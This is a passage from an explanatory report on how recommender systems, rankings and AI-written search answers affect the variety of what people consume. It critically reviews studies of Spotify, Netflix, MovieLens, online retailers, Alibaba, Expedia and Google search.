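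The experiment randomly assigned people to a shelf, but they chose whether to listen. The personalized shelf attracted extra listeners, and if many of them tried only one podcast, average entropy among listeners could fall even if no one's listening became less varied. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a fall of 0.070, almost the same as the overall difference. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that age, gender and account age are enough to identify these people statistically.

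Across all users, including the large majority who never played a podcast, average entropy rose by 21%. A user who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, so each new listener who heard more than one category raised the average. The personalized shelf therefore brought more people to podcasts, but those who would have listened anyway probably heard a slightly narrower mix.

The measure of variety is also crude. Spotify had 13 podcast categories, and the researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags. A person who played only one show scored zero if it had one tag, but scored as if they had sampled four categories if it had four. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in measured variety came from people choosing shows with fewer tags.

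The experiment changed only the home screen, but streams from elsewhere in the app also rose by 10.5%, and their entropy was 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. A simpler possibility is that people who liked a recommended podcast went back to it through search or their library after the shelf disappeared.

The effects faded quickly after the experiment ended. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues conclude that users return to their earlier habits once personalized recommendations stop. The clearest evidence for this comes from the first few weeks after the experiment, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May. On X, by contrast, people kept seeing posts from the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

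### Measuring how similar a listener's songs are

Entropy treats any two categories as equally different. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used a finer measure that takes account of how similar songs are. Software learned from 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, and gave each song a vector of 40 numbers, so that songs that often appear on the same playlists have similar vectors. A listener's centre, μ, is the average of the vectors of the songs they played, weighted by the number of plays. If *w*ⱼ is the number of times the person played song *j*, whose vector is *s*ⱼ, then

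GS = Σ *w*ⱼ cos(*s*ⱼ, μ) / Σ *w*ⱼ

GS stands for generalist-specialist score. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows, so specialists score higher than generalists. If one person plays two nearly identical songs equally often, and another does the same with two songs whose vectors are at right angles, both have an entropy of 1 bit. The first person's GS score is close to 1, but the second's is 0.71 because each song is 45 degrees from the centre.

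Anderson and colleagues applied the score to more than 100 million paying users, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. They classed listening as "organic" if it came from searches, the user's own collections or playlists made by other users, and as "programmed" if it came from personalized playlists, curated playlists or automatic radio stations. Organic listening was typically much more diverse. Users whose listening became more diverse over time also tended to move away from programmed listening.

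Comparing two kinds of listening by the same person removes differences between people, but not differences between occasions. Someone may search for all sorts of music in the evening but put on a radio station of quiet piano pieces while working. The station is narrow because the listener wanted it to be, and without it they might have played one piano album on repeat. The comparison also doesn't show how programmed listening affects the overall variety of what a person hears. If their own choices are all rock and the station plays only jazz, the combination is broader than either part. The two kinds of listening are also hard to separate, since an algorithm ranks search results and people may have compiled a curated playlist.

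*Follow the guides* (2021), a French study of the streaming service Deezer, distinguished algorithmic recommendations from those of human editors. The two could have opposite effects on the diversity of listening, depending on the type of user, so an average over all programmed listening may hide much of the effect of each.

Spotify has commercial reasons to care about variety. Among equally active users, generalists, who listen to a wider range of music, were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. These are associations, and people who love music may both listen more widely and stay longer. But recommending whatever a user is most likely to enjoy at the moment seems to reduce variety. In *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) found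 that models that increased listeners' satisfaction reduced diversity, and they examined four ways of building diversity into the recommender.

### Replacing Netflix's recommender in a simulation

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models how Netflix viewers choose and simulates what they would watch with other recommenders. Netflix has not published an experiment in which it removed personalization. Five of the paper's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

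In the model, a viewer chooses one title or nothing each day. Each title has a value *v* for each viewer, which is the sum of two parts:

*v* = match with the viewer's taste + bonus if Netflix recommends the title

The model estimates taste from what the viewer has watched before, and the size of the bonus depends on the title and its place on the home page. The probability that the viewer chooses title *j* is

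P(*j*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(*v*ₖ))

where the sum covers every title in the catalogue and the 1 stands for watching nothing. The team estimated the model on about two million US users and 7,000 titles over five weeks in early 2025.

It is hard to separate a viewer's taste from the boost a title gets by being recommended, because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway. But its system also shows some titles partly at random to learn how people react. The team assumed that once the model accounts for everything the recommender knows about the viewer and the title, the remaining differences in what people saw were effectively random.

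They then replaced the recommendations with three simpler sets: random titles, the most popular titles for everybody, and titles chosen by matrix factorization, a standard method that infers tastes from patterns in what many people watch. Netflix relied on methods of this kind about ten years earlier. The changes below are relative to the current system.

| Replacement | Viewing | Concentration (HHI) | Gini index |
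|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

"Viewing" is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all titles. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives another kind of effective number: the number of equally watched titles that would produce the same HHI. This number would fall by about 30% with popularity recommendations and about 27% with matrix factorization, but would rise by only 3% with random recommendations.

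The Gini index barely changes because it covers all 7,000 titles, most of which presumably have small audiences under any system. The HHI squares each title's share, so it responds mainly to the biggest hits. If a title's share rises from 5% to 6%, its contribution to the index grows by 44%. The result therefore mostly reflects how far a few hits dominate, and reading it as a 30% loss of variety throughout the catalogue would overstate the change.

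Both measures also cover the audience as a whole. Zielnicki and colleagues do not report how varied each person's viewing would be, so the simulation does not show whether individual viewers' choices on Netflix have narrowed, as individual podcast listeners' choices on Spotify seem to have.

### How far the Netflix result depends on the model

In a separate experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, Netflix showed certain kinds of titles more often and others less often. The resulting shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the model can predict what people watch instead when recommendations change somewhat. But the changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, and much smaller than replacing every recommendation.

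Viewers would probably react to such a step in ways the model leaves out. The bonus reflects people's trust in today's recommendations. According to the paper, they would trust random or generic ones less, so the true loss of viewing might be larger. Viewers might also search more, which would reduce the loss. The tastes in the model come from viewing histories that Netflix's recommender helped shape.

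The matrix factorization figures deserve the most caution because the team used a basic, untuned version that it says does not represent any system Netflix actually ran. The comparison with popularity is more believable, partly because personalized recommendations in the Spotify experiment also spread listening more evenly than popular ones did.

The paper also examines why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. Viewers who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average viewer who gets no recommendation. The paper attributes 51.3% of this gap to the chosen viewers' greater initial interest in the title, 6.8% to the boost a recommendation would give with any viewer, and 41.9% to the extra boost it gives with the chosen viewers. The paper interprets the last figure as a sign of how well Netflix targets its recommendations.

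Much of that extra boost comes from the form of the equation. In the model, the bonus for a given title and position is the same for every viewer, and it multiplies the odds of choosing the title. If a recommendation triples the odds, a viewer with a 0.1% chance of watching goes to 0.3%, while one with a 2% chance goes to 5.8%. The keener viewer gains 3.8 percentage points and the other 0.2. Real viewers may respond this way, but keen viewers might have found the title anyway and gain little from the recommendation. The paper acknowledges that the model does not capture differences in how responsive individual viewers are.

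### Do tastes narrow over time?

The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks, and the Netflix simulation does not cover the long run. Evidence over a longer period comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial site run by a University of Minnesota research lab. Its users rate films and get recommendations but cannot watch films there. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) followed users over their rating histories and measured how similar films were by the tags users had given them. The films the site recommended became slightly more alike over time. Users who took the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than those who did not, and they gave the films they watched higher ratings.

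Nguyen (2014) announced this in a blog post titled *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. The title overstates the evidence, because users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may already have been more curious about films.

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated viewers who cannot be sure whether they will like something until they try it. A viewer who enjoys one heist film learns that they will probably like others, but learns little about musicals. Even without a recommender, each simulated viewer's choices became more similar over time. Recommendations slowed this narrowing by telling viewers about items less like those they had tried, but also made different viewers' choices more alike.

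That last result is the reverse of Spotify's, where personalization narrowed what each person listened to but made listening more varied across the audience. An experiment at an online retailer also found roughly the reverse of Spotify's pattern. However, the simulation and Spotify's experiment had different baselines. The simulated viewers' baseline was no recommendations, while Spotify's control group saw a list of popular podcasts, which already pushed people towards the same few shows.

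### Showing a film and recommending it

A recommendation can help by bringing a film to someone's attention or by telling them that they would probably like a film they already know about. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separated these two effects in a six-month experiment with 1,006 MovieLens users in 2021.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250. The site did not promote films in the first set. It surveyed users about some films from the second set, showing only the title and poster and asking how much they expected to like each film. Films in the third set could appear in the survey and among the eight "top picks" on the home page.

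In the researchers' preferred analysis, people watched 1.2% of the films in the first set. Appearing in the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and being eligible for recommendation added a further 1.8 points. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than learning that the film existed. Recommendations also raised the chance that people opened a film's details page by 4.5 points, from a base of 1.2%, while the survey had no effect on that chance.

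The researchers could not observe viewing directly, and the split between the two effects depends on how they measured it. When they counted every new rating as a viewing, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. A poster in a survey is also a weaker form of exposure than a place on the home page, so some of the "information" effect may come from more prominent display. In a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) still conclude that information matters more than a wider consideration set, particularly for less experienced consumers.

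A film that someone has heard of but would never risk spending an evening on is hardly an option for them. If a recommendation gives them a good reason to try it, their effective option set has grown, even though the catalogue and their awareness of it have not.

### Do recommenders bring niche items to light?

The best argument that recommenders widen people's options is that they help people find more than the hits in a catalogue too large to look through. Spotify had more than 50 million songs in 2019. Without personal recommendations, many people would fall back on charts, advertising and whatever their friends play, all of which favour hits. A recommender can suggest an obscure record to the few thousand people who would love it, which gives them music that suits them better and gives musicians outside the charts an audience.

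Personalization moved podcast listening away from the most popular shows, and far more people found something they wanted to play. Category entropy may understate how much listeners gained, because a gardening enthusiast who gets ten gardening podcasts has less variety than one who gets ten popular shows on ten subjects, but may have more options worth choosing. On MovieLens, people were less sure what to expect from films with few ratings. Recommendations reduced uncertainty only where it was already high, so lesser-known films might benefit most.

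The evidence is weaker for very obscure items. In the Netflix model, targeting helped moderately popular titles more than the biggest hits or the smallest titles. The Gini index for podcasts covers only the top 1,000 shows, so it doesn't measure changes among less popular ones. Personalization alone may also not be enough to spread viewing across more titles. In the simulation, matrix factorization, a personalized method, concentrated viewing almost as much as recommending the same popular titles to everyone, although a tuned version might have done better.

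Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that the smallest titles may be too niche to target effectively. To learn who might like such a title, a recommender has to show it to people who may not want it. Netflix's system already does some of this exploration. In the simulation, showing everyone purely random titles made viewing only slightly less concentrated than it is now and reduced the amount of viewing by 16%.

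## Online shops: recommendations, rank order and paid placement

Many online shops recommend what similar customers have bought, a method known as collaborative filtering. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) uses a mathematical model and a simulation to show how this method can introduce each shopper to new products while concentrating the shop's sales on fewer products.

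In an invented example, four shoppers each buy four packets of tea a year, and each has a different favourite. The shop recommends Assam to everyone because it sold best in the past. The three who don't drink it try it, and then buy two packets of Assam and two of their usual tea each year. For each of these three, the effective number of teas rises from 1 to 2. But Assam's share of the shop's sales rises from 25% to 62.5%. The effective number of teas across all sales therefore falls from 4 to 2.9, and the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.375.

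### How an early lead becomes permanent

Fleder and Hosanagar's model has two products and a series of similar customers. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, or picks one at random if they are tied. Suppose 70% of customers would choose product A without a recommendation, and half of all customers take the recommendation. While A is ahead, the chance that the next customer buys it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85. While B is ahead, that chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The lead may switch early on, but eventually one product stays ahead.

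| Outcome | How often | A's share of sales | B's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | always | 70% | 30% |
| A stays ahead | 73% of the time | 85% | 15% |
| B stays ahead | 27% of the time | 35% | 65% |

With recommendations, the leading product gets about 80% of sales, averaged over the two outcomes, up from 70% without them. In more than a quarter of cases, the leader is the product most customers would not have picked, because a few early sales got it recommended and the recommendation brought it more sales.

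The simulation was more realistic, with 50 products and 50 customers who initially knew only some of the products. It compared two recommenders. The standard one suggested the product that sold best among similar customers. The other also marked down products that were popular with customers in general, which people in the industry told the researchers was common practice.

| Average result | No recommendations | Standard recommender | Recommender that discounts popularity |
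|---|---|---|---|
| Products each customer knew of | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| Gini index for all sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Only the second recommender led customers to buy a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated. With the standard recommender, customers learned of more products but bought fewer different ones.

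When a recommendation only made customers aware of a product, sales concentration hardly changed, and customers ended up with products closer to their tastes. When it also made them much more likely to choose the product, some customers passed over a better match. Either recommender would have spread sales more evenly than a list of the five bestsellers, which produced a Gini index of 0.85.

### A field test at a large retailer

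*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly assigned 1.14 million visitors to one of three versions of its product pages. Most saw no recommendations. About an eighth saw a panel of products that people who bought the item had also bought, and slightly fewer saw a panel based on what people had viewed. The panels usually held six products.

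Both panels made purchases more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar mainly counted sales by narrow subcategory, such as speakers, and got similar results for individual products. With the purchase-based panel, the largest subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the share of the five largest rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The Gini index rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products and from 0.71 to 0.81 for toys, but did not change for clothing.

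The experiment found no consistent change in the variety each person bought, but a change would have been hard to detect because most buyers bought a single item during the two weeks. The individual Gini index also covered all of the shop's more than 900 subcategories, so scores would barely differ between someone who bought from one subcategory (about 0.999) and someone who bought equally from two (about 0.998).

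Lee and Hosanagar's evidence that people explored more comes from links between subcategories that shared a buyer. With the purchase-based panel, each of the five largest subcategories was linked to an average of 52 others, compared with 36 in the control group. That is 43% more, but those five subcategories also had a 45% larger share of sales, and more buyers would create more links even if nobody bought from a wider range of subcategories. The evidence that buyers converged on popular goods is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they explored more.

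The paper also reports that niche products lost market share but sold more in absolute terms, because recommendations increased sales overall. Some of its figures fit poorly with this. With the purchase-based panel, the share of sales from subcategories outside the top quarter fell from 18.5% to 16.0%. Purchases per visitor rose by about 5%, but making up for the lost share would have taken a rise of nearly 16%. The two calculations may not cover exactly the same subcategories, but the claim that niche products sold more is still uncertain.

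### Alibaba without personal data

On Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, recommendations based on personal data had the opposite effect on concentration. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes an experiment on 555,800 customers on one ordinary day in the summer of 2019. For a randomly selected group of them, the homepage algorithm could not use their demographics or their past browsing, clicks and purchases, so it recommended popular products instead.

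The homepage then recommended about 280,000 different products, down from 4 million, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the top 1,000 products received almost 90% of all views, with a Gini index of about 0.97. Customers clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the control group.

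| Change without personal data | All sellers | Small and medium-sized sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product views on the homepage | −34% | −54% | −27% |
| Value of sales from the homepage | −81% | −90% | −79% |

Smaller sellers lost about 90% of their homepage sales and leading sellers about 79%. USC Marshall, another of Sun's employers, states in its summary, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% fall. Among buyers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns. Those groups may have had more trouble finding products in other ways, or the popular products may have suited them less.

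The 81% fall applies only to sales from the homepage recommendations. Yuan and colleagues found that customers used the search bar more when the homepage became less relevant. Extra sales through search made up for 52.8% of the value lost on the homepage. The paper's figures imply that total sales from the two sources fell by roughly 5%. Many of the products that vanished from the homepage were therefore still in customers' effective option sets, though finding them took some extra effort.

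Customers' searches also changed. The popular list showed about 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers looked at 9% more of those products through search, using longer and more specific queries. The list showed about four times as many groceries and furniture products, and customers looked at 20% more of these through search. Customers searching for products such as clothing seem to have been looking for something they already wanted, while those searching for groceries and furniture may have got the idea from the homepage.

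The experiment lasted one day, so neither customers nor sellers had time to adapt. One of the companion paper's four authors worked for Alibaba. A popularity list is also only one way to recommend products without personal data. A shop could instead rotate products from many categories, which would probably sell less than personalized recommendations but would not have to give 1,000 products nearly all the attention. The EU's rule on options without profiling allows either design.

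The results at the two shops are compatible because their baselines differed. The Canadian retailer's control group saw no recommendations, and adding them concentrated sales. Alibaba compared personalized recommendations with recommendations of popular items, and the personalized ones spread attention more widely, as they also did for podcasts on Spotify. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, too, sales were least concentrated without recommendations, more concentrated with personalized ones, and most concentrated with a bestseller list.

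### Hotels in random order

A list can narrow what people consider even if it includes every product and is the same for every user. This is difficult to show with ordinary data because shops put the products they expect people to want at the top, so clicks on the first result may reflect its position or its quality.

Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used an experiment at the travel site Expedia to separate the effect of a hotel's position in the list from the effect of its quality. Some people searching for a hotel saw Expedia's usual ranking, and others saw the hotels in random order. The data covered 166,036 searches over eight months. In the random lists, good and bad hotels were equally likely to appear at the top, so any advantage of the top places came from position alone.

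When Expedia listed hotels in random order, people were more likely to click on those higher in the list. Once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. In Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, presumably because they were better or suited the customer more. Researchers who studied only the usual ranking would have attributed some of that difference to position.

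Position still affects how many bookings a hotel gets, because it affects how many visitors include the hotel in their consideration set. Suppose 10% of visitors open a hotel's page when it is at the top of the list and 3% when it is halfway down, and one in twenty of those who open the page book the hotel at either position. Then 1,000 visitors produce five bookings in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

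Customers might click on the top results because they assume the site puts the best hotels there, or because looking further takes effort. To distinguish these explanations, Ursu used advertisements that Expedia sometimes inserted for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the hotels beneath them down the page. Those hotels got fewer clicks than they did at the same rank without the advertisement. Ursu concluded that position affects clicks mainly by changing the effort of searching. The version published in 2018, also called *The Power of Rankings*, estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92, less than earlier estimates from data without random variation in the order.

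### Paid places and a shop's own products

If position determines which products people look at, sellers have a reason to pay the shop for a prominent position, a practice called paid placement. A shop may also rank its own products above comparable ones from other sellers, which is called self-preferencing. Amazon attracts complaints about both practices because it runs a marketplace, sells advertising on it and competes with the other sellers there.

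Paid placements push other products down the list, as the Expedia advertisements show. If a shop sells six of the 24 places on its first screen, only 18 remain to be filled by rank. The advertisements may displace fewer than six products, because some advertised products would have appeared on the first screen anyway. The harm to the shopper depends on whether the displaced products were better or cheaper than the ones that replaced them.

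Advertising can also widen the options users see. Collaborative filtering rarely recommends new products because they have little sales history, but sellers can pay for placement to get those products their first customers. This helps only sellers who can afford it, and a high bid may reflect a large profit margin rather than a good product.

Self-preferencing is harder to detect than advertising, which usually carries a label. An own-brand product may be at the top because it is cheap and sells well. Researchers can compare it with rival products that have similar prices, ratings and sales, but the feedback loop complicates the comparison. If the shop once ranked its own brand higher, the brand will have sold more, and a ranking based on past sales will keep it near the top after the favouritism has stopped. A comparison that adjusts for past sales would then show no favouritism. Randomly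 changing the position of own-brand products, as Expedia did with hotels, would avoid this problem, but only the shop can do it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states are pursuing an antitrust case against Amazon. The FTC brought the case in 2023, accusing Amazon of, among other things, filling search results with paid advertisements and favouring its own products. The FTC also alleges that Amazon penalizes sellers who charge less elsewhere, for example by suppressing their products in search results, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page hostile to the company. If so, Amazon shoppers would be less likely to see products from some sellers who offer lower prices on other sites.

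Amazon asked the judge on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* on 30 November that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers and that a trial without a jury was due to begin in Seattle on 29 March 2027. That date may change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays to a separate California trial should delay this one.

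The FTC and 22 states filed another suit in late summer 2026, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. That suit concerns how Amazon priced ads, so an FTC victory would not necessarily change how many ads shoppers see.

A more direct EU rule, Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, forbids large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The European Commission designated Amazon's marketplace in 2023. The ban does not stop a shop from selling places in its results to outside sellers.

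### The case for ranking

Platforms reply that ranking saves people the work of searching. Nobody can examine Alibaba's two billion listings, and an unranked list would still favour whichever products happened to come first. On this view, a good ranking widens the choice people actually have, because those willing to open only a few pages see more products that suit them.

The hotel data support this. Ursu used a model of how people search to simulate a list that ranked hotels by their estimated value to customers, highest first. This ranking almost doubled the benefit customers got from searching, raising it by an average of $28.69, or about a fifth of the price of a booking. At least 40% of the gain came from lower search costs, and the rest from better matches. The Alibaba experiment also supports this, since customers had to search more when the homepage stopped showing them relevant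 products.

This is a strong argument for ranking by relevance, but not for every order a shop might choose. People look mostly at the top of the list, so a ranking that saves them effort also gives the shop considerable influence over what they buy. In Ursu's simulation, the company also benefited, with at least 2.55% more bookings and up to 4.59% more revenue. But the simulation did not include income from selling places in the list or larger profits on the company's own products, either of which could make a different order more profitable.

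## Web search: from ranked links to AI-written answers

Pariser worried that Google would give different people different results for the same query, but studies of real searches suggest that what people type and click matters more than such differences. AI-written answers complicate this finding because they offer a conclusion before the user has picked a link.

### What Google showed and what people chose

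*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) compared the news in people's Google results with the news they went on to visit. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved the result pages they were shown. Other records showed which results they followed and which sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. The published version analyzed the search results of 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked.

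The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats in a large Twitter panel shared it) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the preprint's figures for the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. For comparison, the scores of the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* differ by 0.026.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
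| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Even the small gap in the top row may not come from personalization, because everyone typed their own queries. After adjusting for the text of those queries, age and other traits, the researchers found no consistent relationship between party and the news Google showed. Earlier audits using identical queries had also found that Google returned much the same news sites, mostly mainstream national ones.

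Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' contact with partisan news depends more on their own choices than on Google's algorithm. But the bottom row is a poor measure of unaided choice because it includes visits that began on Facebook or another ranked feed. The gap also does not measure variety, since it would be zero if Google had shown everyone the same three newspapers.

### Narrow questions get narrow results

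The wording of a query can narrow the results even if the search engine doesn't personalize them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, and the direction correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm their beliefs.

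In the next studies, people were randomly assigned to run one of two opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 standard deviations (for crime rates) to 1.39 (for nuclear energy). In a check on the caffeine study, people who used different search terms but saw identical results ended up with similar beliefs, so the search results, rather than the wording alone, caused the difference.

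The effect extended to a real choice. In the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and could then take home a caffeinated or a decaffeinated energy drink. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

These experiments compare opposite extremes, but most people's own search terms did not lean either way. The study closest to ordinary searching found a much smaller effect. Half of its 751 participants used their own search terms for caffeine, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point on the belief scale before searching was associated with 0.64 additional points after searching for people who used their own terms, and 0.55 for those who used the broad one. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only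 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so most people who kept their beliefs did so for other reasons.

Users did little to correct the problem themselves, and a second search made no measurable difference. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the effect. Leung and Urminsky then built a search engine that could mix results for the user's own query with results for a balanced one. People who saw the mixture held more positive beliefs about caffeine afterward than people who saw only results for their own query (4.72 versus 4.22), and found the results just as useful and relevant.

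That shift is an average, so it does not show that people with opposite beliefs moved closer together. Google's results for common caffeine searches tended to stress the risks, and adding pages about benefits would make almost anyone more positive. Some of the narrowness may therefore have come from what Google returns about caffeine, regardless of what the searcher believes. Broader results also do not help someone looking up the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, and they can do harm when the missing side of a question is misinformation.

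### Does news from search narrow over time?

*More diverse, more politically varied*, a British study that tracked people's web use, found that those who reached news through search engines, social media and aggregators read a more diverse set of outlets. Partisan outlets also featured more prominently in their reading. But the study compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether anyone's reading is narrowing.

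*Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?* (Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues, 2026) used about a year of browsing histories donated by 179 people in the Netherlands to compare each person's news reading at different times. When people relied more on search or social media, they read a wider range of outlets and topics than when they went directly to news sites. With sustained use, part of the gain in outlets disappeared, but the study found no such decline for topics.

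This is some of the better evidence for gradual narrowing, but search lost only part of its advantage and still broadened people's news overall. The cause is uncertain. Google may have learned which outlets a person prefers, or the person may have found a few favourites and kept clicking on them.

Kiddle and colleagues also warn that comparisons between people can hide opposite patterns within each person's reading. For example, people with little interest in news might rely on search and read two outlets a month, while enthusiasts type in the outlets' addresses and read six. Comparing the two groups would suggest that search narrows reading, even if each person reads more outlets in months when they search more.

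### Pages consulted, sources displayed and the answer itself

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results for many searches. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran a sample of real queries and found that AI answered 67% of those in the United States in 2025, up from 42% in 2024. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found overviews for 51.5% of a different sample of real queries in December 2025. The rate ranged from 17% for shopping keywords to 95% for complicated questions that need an explanation, so any overall figure depends on the mix of queries.

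With ranked links, the results are the sources the user sees. An AI-written answer separates the pages the system consults from the sources it displays and the information it gives the reader. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) could observe all three in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* because 613 chatbot users donated their conversations, including search logs.

| Assistant | Pages retrieved per prompt | Pages cited per answer | Share of retrieved pages cited |
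|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

(The second column covers only prompts with logged queries, so the columns do not multiply exactly.)

Citations may not show every page that shaped an answer. In the donated conversations and a set of controlled tests, between 14% and 53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had no support in the cited pages but were supported by pages the assistant had retrieved and not cited. A match does not prove that the assistant took the claim from that page, since it may have come from the model's training data.

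The assistants also searched different parts of the web. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in the results ChatGPT and Grok retrieved, but never appeared in Claude's. The choice of assistant therefore affects which pages an answer can draw on, and few users are likely to know how.

### More pages than a person would reach

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared ordinary Google search with AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity on 4,706 queries. More than 40% of the links in Google's AI Overviews were outside the top 100 ordinary results for the same query. When counted by website instead of by page, 53% were outside the top ten and 27% outside the top 100. People rarely look past the first ten results, so AI Overviews draw on pages that hardly anyone would have reached by scrolling. These link counts don't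 measure the quality of those pages.

Grossman and colleagues measured how much the source lists of three Google products overlap, using Jaccard similarity:

J = pages in both lists / pages in at least one list

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average score was 0.18 between ordinary search and AI Overviews, 0.16 between ordinary search and the Gemini chatbot, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. If each list has nine pages, close to the actual average, these scores correspond to about 2.7, 2.5 and 1.8 shared pages. Overlap was lowest for product and local queries.

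A results page with an AI overview links to about 15 different pages, compared with nine for the ordinary results alone. The overview also pushes the ordinary links down the screen, which may reduce clicks on them, as advertisements did for hotels on Expedia.

Different pages can still come from the same websites. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), ordinary Google search and AI Overviews shared 68 of their 100 most common websites. Search GPT, an OpenAI-based system in the same study, shared only about a quarter of its top 100 with either. It cited a median of three sources per answer, compared with nine or ten links on a page of ordinary results, and relied more on encyclopedias and news organizations. A reader with a factual question might reasonably prefer this shorter list of what seem to be more heavily edited sources.

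### How evenly answers spread their citations

The counts so far describe single queries, but it also matters whether the same sources recur across many queries. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The Gini index, which measures how unequally citations were spread across websites, was 0.68 for the four engines combined and ranged from 0.49 (Copilot) to 0.65 (ChatGPT) for single engines. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of citations, while 59.1% of the 7,675 websites appeared only once.

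The Gini index of 0.68 is high partly because many sites are rarely cited, so it does not necessarily mean that the range of sources is narrow. An engine that cites one website 21 times and nine others once each has an index of 0.6. If it stopped citing the nine, its index would fall to 0 even though it relied on a single website, because the calculation leaves out sites with no citations. The study also did not compare AI answers with ordinary search results, so it cannot show whether AI answers concentrate attention more than ranked links do.

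A large number of websites also does not guarantee as many independent sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of those it could read. Several such pages might repeat the same claims in different words.

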